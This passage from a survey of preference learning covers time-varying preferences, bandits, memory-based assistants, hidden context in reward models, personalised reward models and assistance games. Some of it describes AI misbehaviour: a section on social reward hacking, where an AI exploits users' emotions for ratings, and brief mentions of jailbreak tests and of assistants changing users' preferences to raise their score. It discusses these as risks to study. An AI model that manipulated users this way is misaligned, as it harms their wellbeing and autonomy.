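Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply the same idea to language models. They start from a Bradley–Terry model in which the scores can differ from one time t to another, and they aim to learn the scores for the present time, T. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the original model was:

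s(a) = τ log(π(a) / π₀(a))

Here π(a) and π₀(a) are the probabilities that the trained and original models give answer a to the same prompt, and τ sets how strongly training holds the new model to the old one. Training then raises the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) adds a discount γ between 0 and 1, and minimises the sum over all comparisons of

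γ^(T − t − 1) × log(1 + exp(−(s(chosen) − s(rejected))))

With γ = 1, this is ordinary DPO.

The method allows preferences to change suddenly as well as gradually. If θₜ is a list of d numbers that describes preferences at time t, Son and colleagues assume only that the total distance θ moves over T time steps stays below a known limit B, which they call the variation budget. θ may move that whole distance in one jump. In theory, the recommended γ is then 1 − √(B/(dT)). With d = 8 and T = 100, γ is about 0.965 when B = 1 and about 0.93 when B = 4.

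For a simple class of models, Son and colleagues prove a limit on regret, which is how far the trained model falls short of the best one for today's preferences. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit is

d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons, spread over the whole period. If B stays the same, halving this limit takes sixteen times as much data. But if people drift at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n, and the limit rises as n^(1/4). Collecting data for longer then gives no guarantee of getting closer to what people want today.

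NS-DPO did well on simulated drift in experiments with the language model Llama 2. In one experiment, opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for the methods that ignore time. In another, the labels switched from one reward model's judgements to another's. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, NS-DPO was ahead by as much as 20 points. It matched ordinary DPO when preferences did not change.

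Son and colleagues also tried adding the date to every prompt, which in effect gives a fixed function one more input, but this barely helped. Although the function could have represented the change in preferences, the model did not learn to use the date.

None of these experiments followed real people over time, and in some of them the researchers set γ using the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know. A single γ also discounts old evidence about every preference at the same rate, though Jonas's taste in films may change every year while his wish for honesty never does. And if he likes walks each summer and kitchens each winter, the evidence from last summer will have lost most of its weight by the time the next one arrives.

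A reward model could adjust to each person by reading a few of their recent comparisons, without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies this approach and argues that a set of reward models prepared in advance adapts poorly to changing preferences. It also proves that the method can identify new preferences correctly if it records how long people take to choose as well as what they choose. Response times help because a quick choice usually indicates a strong preference, and the choice alone doesn't show how strong the preference is.

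### Learning by trying things out

NS-DPO learns from existing comparisons, while a bandit algorithm chooses what to try next. A dueling bandit shows a person two of K options in each round, observes which one they prefer, and updates its estimate of how often each option beats the others.

Researchers first had to change how they measured success. The traditional measure compares an algorithm with the best single fixed choice over the whole period, while dynamic regret compares each choice with the option that is best in that round. *ANACONDA* (2022) gives the example of two options, the first better for half the rounds and the second for the other half. An algorithm that always plays the first option has no regret under the traditional measure, because no single fixed choice does better, but it picks the worse option in half the rounds.

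*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) presents an algorithm whose dynamic regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(SKT), where K is the number of options and S is the number of times preferences switch. If preferences instead change continuously by a total of V, regret grows as V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3). The paper also proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. Leaving out constants, the bound for ten options, 10,000 rounds and four switches is about 630 in total, or 0.06 per round. With 400 switches, it rises to 0.63 per round, which guarantees nothing because the most an algorithm can lose in a round is 0.5.

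These results require the algorithm to know S or V in advance. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, asked whether an algorithm could succeed without knowing either and ignore harmless changes. They call a shift significant if it leaves no option that would have been safe to keep choosing.

Suk and Agarwal prove that every algorithm fails badly, with a regret of at least T/8, in at least one case like the following. Suppose Jonas can take a walk, have lunch or watch a film. On energetic Sundays he always prefers the walk to the film, but he only just prefers the walk to lunch and lunch to the film. On tired Sundays these preferences are reversed. Each kind of Sunday is equally likely, and the assistant can't tell which it is. Lunch is always safe, because it is nearly as good as his favourite. But for any two options the assistant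 shows him, he picks each half the time, so the data don't identify lunch as the safe choice.

They also show when a learner can succeed. At each moment, the person's preferences must rank the options so that, for any three, the gap between the best and worst is at least as large as either of the other two gaps and no larger than their sum. The Bradley–Terry model always meets both conditions. Jonas's Sunday preferences break the second, because the gap between his best and worst options is far larger than the two smaller gaps combined. In practice, the assistant could avoid the problem by asking him how tired he is.

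*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) reduces the computation needed to track changing preferences. It discounts old data using a fixed amount of computation and memory per round, and its guarantees cover both gradual drift and sudden switches. But any bandit algorithm has to keep testing options that look worse, because otherwise it can't detect when one of them has become better. A search engine can run these tests on a few of its millions of searches, whereas each test would take up one of Jonas's Sundays.

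### Inferring changing goals from behaviour

Even a fixed reward function is hard to identify with inverse reinforcement learning, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The problem gets worse if the reward can change at every step. If Jonas sees Mara on three Sundays and goes cycling on the fourth, his goals may have changed that week, or he may have wanted variety all along.

Learning methods can track shifting preferences by assuming that some kinds of change are more likely than others. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for explanations in which the reward switches only a few times, or for rewards that combine a small set of shared features differently over time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) assumes a person pursues each subgoal for a while before moving to another.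 *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (2023) learns from existing recordings of behaviour, without new interaction, and allows the reward to change both within and between recordings.

These assumptions suit someone who cooks dinner and then cleans the kitchen. They work less well for Jonas if he alternates his Sundays between Mara and his cycling club, because a method that favors few switches may treat half of those choices as mistakes.

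Another approach is to keep updating the estimate without trying to date the changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) does this with a constant step size, whereas many algorithms use steps that shrink over time. In the simplest case, a learner moves its estimate 3% of the way towards each new observation. Each new observation then multiplies the influence of earlier ones by 0.97, as in the example of long and short answers. The trade-off is also the same, because larger steps let the estimate adjust faster to a sudden change but make it more sensitive to random variation.

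### Assistants that keep notes

All these methods respond to repeated choices, but a friend who heard that Jonas's knees had given out would immediately stop suggesting long walks. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes changing a model's internal weights as the slowest way to correct its behaviour. An assistant with a written memory can update its notes after a single conversation without changing its weights.

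*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to keep five written hypotheses about the user, each with a weight. After each choice, the system multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose it starts with only two equally weighted hypotheses, that Jonas wants short answers and that he wants detailed ones. He picks a short answer, which the first hypothesis gave a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. After ten such choices, the second hypothesis has a weight of about one in a million. If Jonas then changed his mind, he would have to pick ten detailed answers to make the weights equal again.

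Multiplication alone therefore assumes a preference that doesn't change. HyperTrace guards against this by revising, merging and replacing hypotheses as the conversation continues. It also decides how far each session should alter long-term memory, using the weight

α = (1 − e^(−m)) × √(1 − H)

where m is the number of informative turns and H runs from 0, if one hypothesis has all the support, to 1, if support is evenly spread. Three turns and an H of 0.2 give an α of 0.85. One short but decisive conversation can thus displace most of what earlier sessions had established, although topic labels limit where the new belief applies.

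Shen and colleagues tested the system on 50 people from a dataset of real feedback. After 20 turns, it predicted their choices 61% of the time, compared with 54% for the best alternative. For 50 simulated users, the figures were 38% and 30%.

Unlike ordinary notes, each record in *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores a claim about the user together with the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and whether it is active, superseded or retracted. The system therefore doesn't treat oat milk ordered for one delivery as a lasting taste, or conclude that the user is vegetarian because they bought a vegetarian meal for a partner. The system rewrites its records from the raw history whenever the history or the request changes.

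HabitusMem did better than other memory systems on two tests, one on answering questions and the other on completing tasks such as ordering food. But when a history in the question-answering test is too long, the system keeps only the beginning, so a recent change may be cut off. Its training checks the format of the records but not whether they are true.

Notes can keep up with very fast change, as long as the evidence appears in conversation and the assistant understands what it implies. If Jonas says "I don't enjoy long walks any more", the assistant can easily update the note. If he mentions only that he has seen a surgeon about his knees, the assistant has to infer that long walks may no longer suit him.

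### Do models notice that a preference has changed?

Li and colleagues designed HorizonBench to test this kind of inference. They used their survey of 160 people to set how often life events change preferences. Language models then wrote six months of conversations for each of 360 imaginary users, averaging about 4,300 turns per user. When a life event changes a user's preference, the user mentions the event but not the new preference, which later conversations sometimes reveal.

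One imaginary user, a restaurant owner, likes the assistant to encourage her with stories when she is upset about a break-up. After several events, including a fire at the restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt", and the model being tested must choose among five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan, another is a story, which fits her old preference, and the remaining three use other styles.

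The benchmark has 4,245 questions, 59% of them about preferences that have changed. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. These low scores are partly due to how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without seeing the history, which removed 91% of the candidates, including those whose wording gave the answer away. When they required only three of the five to be wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The scores therefore don't show how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use.

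If the models' wrong answers had been spread evenly over the four wrong options, 25% would have been the outdated option. The average was 29.2% (95% confidence interval 26.9% to 31.4%), and all 25 models were above 25%. But almost all of the excess comes from the questions written by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2%. It was 25.7% on questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those by Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote more than half the benchmark.

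Models also did poorly on preferences that had never changed, answering 27.9% of those questions correctly, compared with 25.1% when the preference had changed. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences, so change makes the task harder, but it accounts for only a small part of the difficulty. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models followed fixed preferences less well when histories were longer and users expressed themselves less directly.

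The most informative experiment tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full history, Gemini 4 Argon answered 63.5% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 28.5%. When Li and colleagues kept only the relevant conversations, the scores fell to 58.0% and 27.0%. Difficulty finding the evidence among months of small talk therefore doesn't explain the models' errors.

Next, the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 22 for GPT-6 Astra. A paraphrase that never named the preference raised accuracy nearly as much, so the models weren't just matching words. Evidently, both models could act on some changes that they had failed to infer. But GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time, so it often didn't apply a preference the user had just stated.

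Part of this gain could come from questions with debatable answers. A language model invented each link between an event and a new preference, and a real restaurant owner might want stories more than ever after a fire. For 60 questions, Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the event. A majority chose the intended new preference on 86.7% of them. On the 42 questions where all three agreed, stating the change still raised accuracy compared with the full history, from 33% to 57% for GPT-6 Astra and from 76% to 83% for Gemini 4 Argon. The sample is small, but the result suggests that unclear answers don't explain the whole gain.

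Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43% when it read ten turns picked by a search tool instead of the full history. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. This happens because the question and the conversation can have few words in common, as with a question about how to encourage someone and a conversation about a fire.

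Memory systems didn't help either. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, which writes memories as conversations arrive, and 19.3% without it. The two newer models also took their own notes from the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for it. Using only these notes and the final conversation, Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.0% and GPT-6 Astra 21.5%, both lower than when they read the conversations directly. If a model misses the meaning of an event when it writes its notes, it can't go back to the conversation to find it.

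### Real dialogues and newer tests

*AlpsBench* by Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) starts from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. In one task, a model receives a set of memories about a user and a new dialogue, and must keep, add or modify memories as needed. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses memories or makes them up. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 0.78, and several other models scored about 0.75.

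Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a ceiling that even the strongest models have reached. But the two people who checked the answers agreed at only 0.84 on the same kind of score, so the best model may be fairly close to what the task allows. GPT-5.2 generated the new dialogues that call for an update, which makes the changes less natural than the original conversations and may have given GPT-5.2 an advantage.

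Other results from AlpsBench support HorizonBench's distinction between finding a statement and inferring a preference. Two models picked the relevant memory out of 1,000 irrelevant ones about 94% of the time, but GPT-4.1-mini recovered only 0.3% of the facts that users expressed indirectly, compared with 55% of those they stated directly.

One memory system, EverMemOS, raised the model's score for using facts about the user from 0.41 to 0.72. But all seven memory systems made the model worse at separating real facts from role-play. For example, an assistant with such a system might list "ship's captain" on the CV of a user who had only pretended to be one.

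Neither benchmark tests how people want an assistant to behave while it works, such as whether it should ask before sending a message. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), a separate group at New York University Abu Dhabi, studied these preferences in *Why Bother Me Again?* using four simulated users based on television characters. Each user worked with an assistant for 99 sessions over four months, and five of their preferences changed after something the assistant did turned out badly. The users never stated their preferences outright and showed them only through their reactions.

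Assistants with memory systems that search for relevant passages were no better at choosing the right behaviour than assistants with no memory. Even when the correct preference was in its context, the assistant often reverted to its default behaviour. Keeping notes in files improved its choices, but the assistant then applied the preferences too widely. For example, a user who is happy for it to act alone at work might still want to approve every message it sends to her family.

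## How do preference models handle context and relationships?

Preferences also vary between situations, even when the person hasn't changed. Jonas and Mara tease each other about their failures, but neither would do that to a stranger. An assistant that drafts Jonas's messages therefore has to know who he is writing to.

Suppose a company trains a reward model for this job. It finds people who have just failed at something, shows each of them a teasing message and a sympathetic one from the same sender, and asks which they would rather receive. The sender's close friends choose the teasing message in 90% of comparisons, and strangers choose it in 10%. Friends supply 30% of the data, but the company doesn't record who they are. Overall, the teasing message wins this share of comparisons:

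0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of ln(0.34/0.66), or about −0.66, between the teasing message's score and the sympathetic one's. The true gaps are about +2.2 for friends and −2.2 for strangers, so the learned gap is wrong for both groups. An assistant that picks the higher-scoring message never teases anyone, so when Mara comes last in a baking competition, it drafts her a sympathetic message. Collecting more data in the same way wouldn't help, and if friends supplied more than half of it, the assistant would tease everyone, including strangers.

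### Training as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be a relationship, the rater's income, the day of the week or the instructions that raters followed. They prove that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count:

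Borda count of a = average, over the other options b, of P(a preferred to b)

Training raises an option's score if the option wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if the option wins less often. If we ignore a small penalty on large scores, the scores stop changing when each option's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores end up in the same order as the actual win rates.

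With only two messages, the one most recipients prefer wins. With more, the winner can depend on which other messages the company included. Suppose 60% of recipients rank sympathy first, then a joke, then advice, then silence. The other 40% rank the joke first, then advice, then silence, then sympathy. Sympathy beats each alternative in 60% of comparisons, so its average win rate is 60%. The joke's average is (40% + 100% + 100%)/3 = 80%, so it gets the highest score. If the company had left out advice and silence, sympathy would have won.

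Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Say 80% of the students are well off and find information about grants for poorer students slightly annoying (−1), while the other 20% badly need it (+20). The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2, but the information loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The same paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. But a system that did count intensity would favour whoever had the most extreme preferences.

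Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. In one version, each option has an average μ and a spread σ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread is a sign that something hidden affects how people judge the option.

They tested this on comparisons that Anthropic had collected, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labeling which was which. The information available to the model explained 89% of the variation in scores when it trained on the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and only 53% for the two combined. The method had detected that the combined data mixed two standards. They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored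 the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. A version that penalized answers with widely spread scores did so for 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

Lowering a message's score because opinions about it differ is a good precaution against jailbreaks but a poor way to handle friendship, since it would give the assistant one more reason never to send the teasing message. The distribution of scores can show that people disagree about teasing, but not who likes it. Detecting even that disagreement requires comparisons among several messages. With a single pair and a win rate of 34%, an average gap of −0.41 with a combined spread of 1 fits exactly as well as an average gap of −4.1 with a combined spread of 10.

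### Stating the context

The obvious fix is to give the reward model the context it lacks. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split preference modeling into identifying the context and then judging the options within it. They show that the total error is at most the sum of the errors in the two steps.

For example, the true gap for a close friend is +2.2. Suppose the model would estimate +1.8 if told that Mara is a close friend, but it treats her as a stranger and estimates −2.0. Misjudging what friends like contributes 0.4 to the error, and mistaking the relationship contributes 3.8. In a case like this, a developer should spend the money on identifying people's relationships rather than on collecting more comparisons.

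To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preferred answer. For example, a student who wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza needs nutritional facts for one class and sales figures for a business competition. Without the context, every model they tested got about 50% right. Given a one-sentence description of what mattered, an existing reward model with 7 billion parameters got 87% right, and further training on such reversals raised this to 98.5%. On a separate dataset built by other researchers, the same training raised accuracy from 68% to 79%.

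Models sometimes ignored the context. When the instructions were to rate poor answers higher, the original reward model still agreed with people's ordinary preferences 65% of the time on real chatbot conversations. Agreement fell to 52% after the extra training, but a model that followed the instructions would have been far below 50%.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) reduces the data needed by assuming that context changes how much each feature matters while the underlying preference stays the same. For example, a robot's owner always puts safety before speed, but the robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, and 12 people taught it their own preferences in person. To fit teasing into this scheme, a designer would have to find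 something both friends and strangers want, such as feeling accepted, and let closeness determine how a joke affects it.

*MiCRo* (2025) trains several reward models on ordinary comparisons, partly from Pitis and colleagues' data, and then trains a router that weights each model according to the context. No one has to label the contexts in advance.

### Inferring the kind of person

Context is often unstated, but a person's earlier choices contain clues to it. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains one network to turn several comparisons by the same person into a short list of numbers, z, that represents what kind of user that person is. A second network takes z and an answer as input and scores the answer.

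The principle is the same as in HyperTrace, which reweights written hypotheses about its user after each choice. If 30% of people like teasing and choose it 90% of the time, while the rest choose it 10% of the time, then a new user choosing it once raises the probability that they like teasing from 30% to 79%.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who cared only about helpfulness or only about honesty, using questions on which the two types disagreed. A standard reward model got 50% right, and theirs got 75%. With four types of user, who sometimes agreed, the scores were 53% and 61%.

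But the message assistant needs a variable that describes the relationship between two people, and the user type z describes only one of them. Mara likes being teased by Jonas but would hate it from her dentist, so her past choices fit both types.

### Newer personalised models

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also condition on a hidden description of the user. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, instead train a shared starting point for the reward model, which can then be adapted to a new person with a few comparisons. A simpler approach is to paste the user's past choices into the model's prompt.

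Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found a serious weakness in that simple approach. When they reversed the labels on users' past choices, so that each history described someone with the opposite tastes, only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. Including the histories greatly improved accuracy on the training data, so the models did use them, but they apparently relied on cues such as which questions a user had asked and made little use of which answers the user had chosen.

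Their own method writes each past choice into a small part of the model's weights, W:

new W = old W + η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with higher reward, and η sets the step size. A new answer then scores higher if it resembles answers the user chose and lower if it resembles answers the user rejected. With this method, reversing the history changed 78% of the predictions.

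The table gives Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures for reward models built on a small Llama model. All the users are simulated. In the dataset for the last column, each user is a combination of existing reward models in different proportions.

| Method | Two opposed types | Four types | Mixed reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
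| Poddar and colleagues | 50.2% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Kim and Kim | 50.6% | 59.2% | 50.1% |
| Cai and colleagues | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

The largest gain, about 25 points, comes from users whom researchers designed to disagree about everything. The gain shrinks to 6 points with four types of users who partly agree. Poddar and colleagues' method also does no better than chance on the two opposed types in this test, although it got about 75% in their own. The earlier result seems fragile, whichever difference between the tests explains this. They used different base models, and the original drew each user's past choices from a small set of survey-like questions, which may have made the types easier to recognise.

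In the simplest version of Wang and colleagues' method, with one adapted layer, the updates from each choice are added together, so the order of the choices makes no difference and a choice from five years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. Wang and colleagues leave preferences that change over time to future work.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick which answer suits a particular user. Its 2,830 questions come from an existing dataset that lists what each user wanted from an answer. Each question has two answers, one that meets those wishes and one that avoids them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time in the three subject areas, without seeing anything about the user. Poddar and colleagues' method, which was trained for the task, scored 58% to 67%, but the test has only one question per user,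 which disadvantages methods that learn from a person's history.

Ma and colleagues say a model could predict personal preferences without knowing the person because personal wishes partly overlap with what everyone likes. Another possible reason is that the rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful. Human raters gave them averages between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with at least 4.9 for the chosen answers, so a model could often find the right answer by picking the more helpful one.

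### Knowing when a preference applies

An assistant can know a user's preference and still apply it at the wrong time. *PairPref* (2026) gives models a remembered preference and two situations, only one of which calls for it. In one example, the user likes pour-over coffee, but the only coffee available in the second situation comes from an urn. The model told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

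When the eight models wrote their own answers, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. The rate was about the same for pairs in which the model had already picked the right replies from a list. That a model can recognise a suitable reply is therefore weak evidence that it will write one, and developers who test a reward model only on ready-made answers could miss the problem.

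HyperTrace is designed to learn how widely each preference applies. A hypothesis about a user's preference starts with one topic, and its scope widens only if it keeps explaining the user's choices on other topics. Shen and colleagues give the example of someone who wants direct answers about code but broader, more engaging answers to everyday questions. The same approach could work for relationships if the system labelled its hypotheses by person as well as by topic.

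### What fits the role

All these methods learn from what individuals choose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, start instead from the kind of relationship two parties have. They describe a user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot answers that it can't discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. From a mental-health app, this would be an obvious failure. From a maths tutor or a financial adviser, Earp and colleagues think it might be a sensible limit. (A decent human tutor would surely do a little more than change the subject, so the role can't settle everything.)

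Their theory says that relationships serve four functions to different degrees:

- care, which means helping according to need without expecting anything specific back
- transaction, in which each side keeps track of what it gives and gets
- hierarchy, in which one side has authority over the other
- mating, which covers sexual and romantic bonds

Each type of relationship has norms about which functions it should and shouldn't serve. Friends should care for each other but shouldn't keep track of who owes whom. A boss may give orders to an employee but may not flirt with one. In an American sample, these norms predicted people's moral judgements better than the two people's kinship or social closeness did.

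A designer could use such norms by telling the reward model whether the AI is acting as a tutor, an assistant or a companion. The function would stay fixed, with the role as one more input. But the norms differ between cultures and change over time. Doctors, for example, once decided for their patients and now more often decide with them. Earp and colleagues also stress that their theory describes people's expectations and doesn't establish whether they are right, which leaves open who should set the standards for an AI's role.

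AI systems also fit some roles badly. A friend cares about you for your own sake, whereas an AI companion's behaviour depends on its programming and often on a subscription. Frequent reminders of this may hurt users, but without them users may confide more than they should. The company can also change the relationship without asking users. After an update, the companion app Replika stopped responding to sexual advances, and some users were distressed. A reward model given only the role "companion" cannot represent what that change meant to someone with a long history with the app.

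### Relationships that change the user

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should judge an AI system partly by how a long relationship with it affects the user. Such a relationship can change what she wants, and she may rate the AI more generously because she is fond of it.

This leads to a risk that Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social and emotional cues to get short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. The DR-MDP's influence incentives already cover part of this risk. Kirk and colleagues add a reason to expect stronger influence in a relationship: people take advice more readily from those they feel close to.

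Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts that developers must resolve: whether to serve what users want now or what would help them grow, how to keep users' choices their own when the AI is shaping their preferences, and how to balance AI companionship against human friendship. Naming these conflicts is useful, but the paper doesn't explain how much weight developers should give each side. Its argument is mainly conceptual, supported by users' stories and older research on how people respond to computers. The month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, which Kirk ran with other colleagues, provides more direct evidence that attachment can grow even as enjoyment fades.

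In the paper's account of close relationships, each side's behaviour affects the other, the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one side's place, and past interactions influence later ones. Kirk and colleagues expect personalised assistants to seem irreplaceable because they accumulate knowledge about their users. But such an assistant is easier to replace than Mara. If Jonas could move his whole history to a rival assistant, he might not mind the switch, whereas Oskar could not take Mara's place even with a complete record of her friendship with Jonas. Still, some users grieve when a particular AI companion shuts down, so a copy of the data might not be enough for them either.

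### Could a model represent attachment to Mara?

A model that knows only the type of relationship will treat any two close friends with the same qualities alike. The simplest way to represent Jonas's attachment to Mara in particular is to add a term for the pair:

score = f(companion's qualities, type of relationship, occasion) + b(Jonas, Mara)

If b is zero, Jonas would be as happy with another friend who is as funny and loyal as Mara. If b is 3, someone else's company has to be more than 3 points better in other respects before he prefers it. That may be reasonable for choosing whom to see on a single Sunday, but it would be a poor guide to whether he should end his friendship with Mara, which a model would have to treat as a separate choice.

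Some existing methods could include such a term. A stated context can name Mara and describe her history with Jonas. Wang and colleagues' summaries cover the prompt as well as the answer, so their model could in principle learn that jokes suit messages to Mara but not to the dentist. A hidden user type can't capture this difference without a second variable for the other person. Relational norms can establish what friends in general owe each other, but not which friend Jonas wants to see.

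Collecting the data would be harder than building the model. Developers would need to identify the same people across many occasions and observe choices that distinguish Jonas's attachment to Mara from his liking for her qualities. For example, they could look at what Jonas did when someone wittier was free on the same day, or whether he still visited when Mara was ill and poor company. Ordinary preference datasets, which compare two answers to one prompt, contain nothing like this.

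Other people's choices wouldn't help much, because nobody else has this friendship. When data are scarce, statisticians often pull each estimate towards the average. If the average is given the weight of ten comparisons, after five comparisons involving Mara the model keeps only 5/(5 + 10), or a third, of the observed difference between her and Jonas's average friend, so it would underestimate his closest friendships most.

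Even unlimited data on Jonas's choices couldn't settle what b stands for. A model of affection has to capture both identity and shared history, but his choices can't separate the two because only Mara was there for those twenty years. Researchers could ask Jonas whether he would love a perfect copy of her, as in Parfit's thought experiment, but he has probably never thought about it and would make up his answer on the spot.

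The assistant would also need to know how Mara responds, such as whether she laughed at the last joke or went quiet. Jonas can consent to an assistant keeping records about him, but these records would be about Mara, and she might well refuse.

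## What could guide an AI instead of a fixed objective?

Even if Jonas's assistant had a good model of his friendship with Mara and updated it every week, someone would still have to decide what the assistant should do with the model. If the assistant maximised a score, it could raise the score by changing Jonas. Researchers have proposed several other ways to guide an AI. Each lets something vary that a fixed objective function holds constant, but each may also keep something else fixed, such as a rule for updating the objective or for judging which changes in a person are acceptable.

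### An assistant that isn't sure what you want

Russell's alternative to the standard model is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In the game, a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with several guesses about the reward, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities based on what the person says and chooses and how they correct the machine.

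A machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to ask. Suppose the assistant could book a weekend at the lake for Jonas and Mara. It estimates a 60% chance that Jonas would value the trip at +10 and a 40% chance that he would value it at −10, because of his knees. Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking first and booking only if he says yes has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so asking is better unless the interruption takes away more than 4 points. By similar reasoning, the machine should let a person switch it off, because someone who reaches for the switch probably has information it lacks.

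This reason to ask gets weaker as the machine becomes more confident. At 99% certainty that Jonas wants the trip, booking is worth 9.8 and asking 9.9, so asking gains only 0.1. That is fine if the confidence is justified, since an assistant that asks about everything would be annoying. But a machine can be confident and wrong if what Jonas wants is not among the possibilities it considers. If it considers only functions that never change, it will treat his change of mind as a series of odd choices.

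Designers can make the assistant account for the possibility that Jonas's preferences have changed. If it always allows a 5% chance that he has changed his mind since it last asked, booking the trip is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5, so the benefit of asking never falls below half a point. But if the assistant can also cause such changes, designers have to decide which of Jonas's preferences count, and the assistance game has no rule for that.

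Spizzirri objects that assistance games still assume that the person has a utility function to discover. If Jonas has no ranking between the job abroad and staying near Mara, more evidence can't reveal one. A set of utility functions could represent the missing ranking, but using a set gives up the idea that there is one correct function to learn.

### What people pay attention to when they choose

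A machine that learns only how Jonas ranks his options doesn't learn why he ranks them that way. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to collect people's reasons directly. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely a means to something else. In their example, someone choosing a restaurant for a meal with a dear friend checks that it is open and looks for a place intimate enough for them to reconnect. Of these two criteria, only intimacy reflects what she values.

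In their method, a chatbot interviews people about meaningful choices they have made and what they attended to when making them. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The cards are more specific than a word like "honesty". One person's card might be about matching her claims to the strength of the evidence, and another's about noticing whether what he says feels true to himself.

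The researchers combine the cards into a moral graph. Each link records a judgement that one value is wiser than another in a particular context. A value is wiser, in their sense, if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other value in that context. Suppose participants consider what to say to a friend who has come last in a baking competition. Some focus on sparing her embarrassment, and others on helping her laugh about it without pretending it went well. If participants judge that helping her laugh about it already spares her embarrassment, the graph links the first value to the second.

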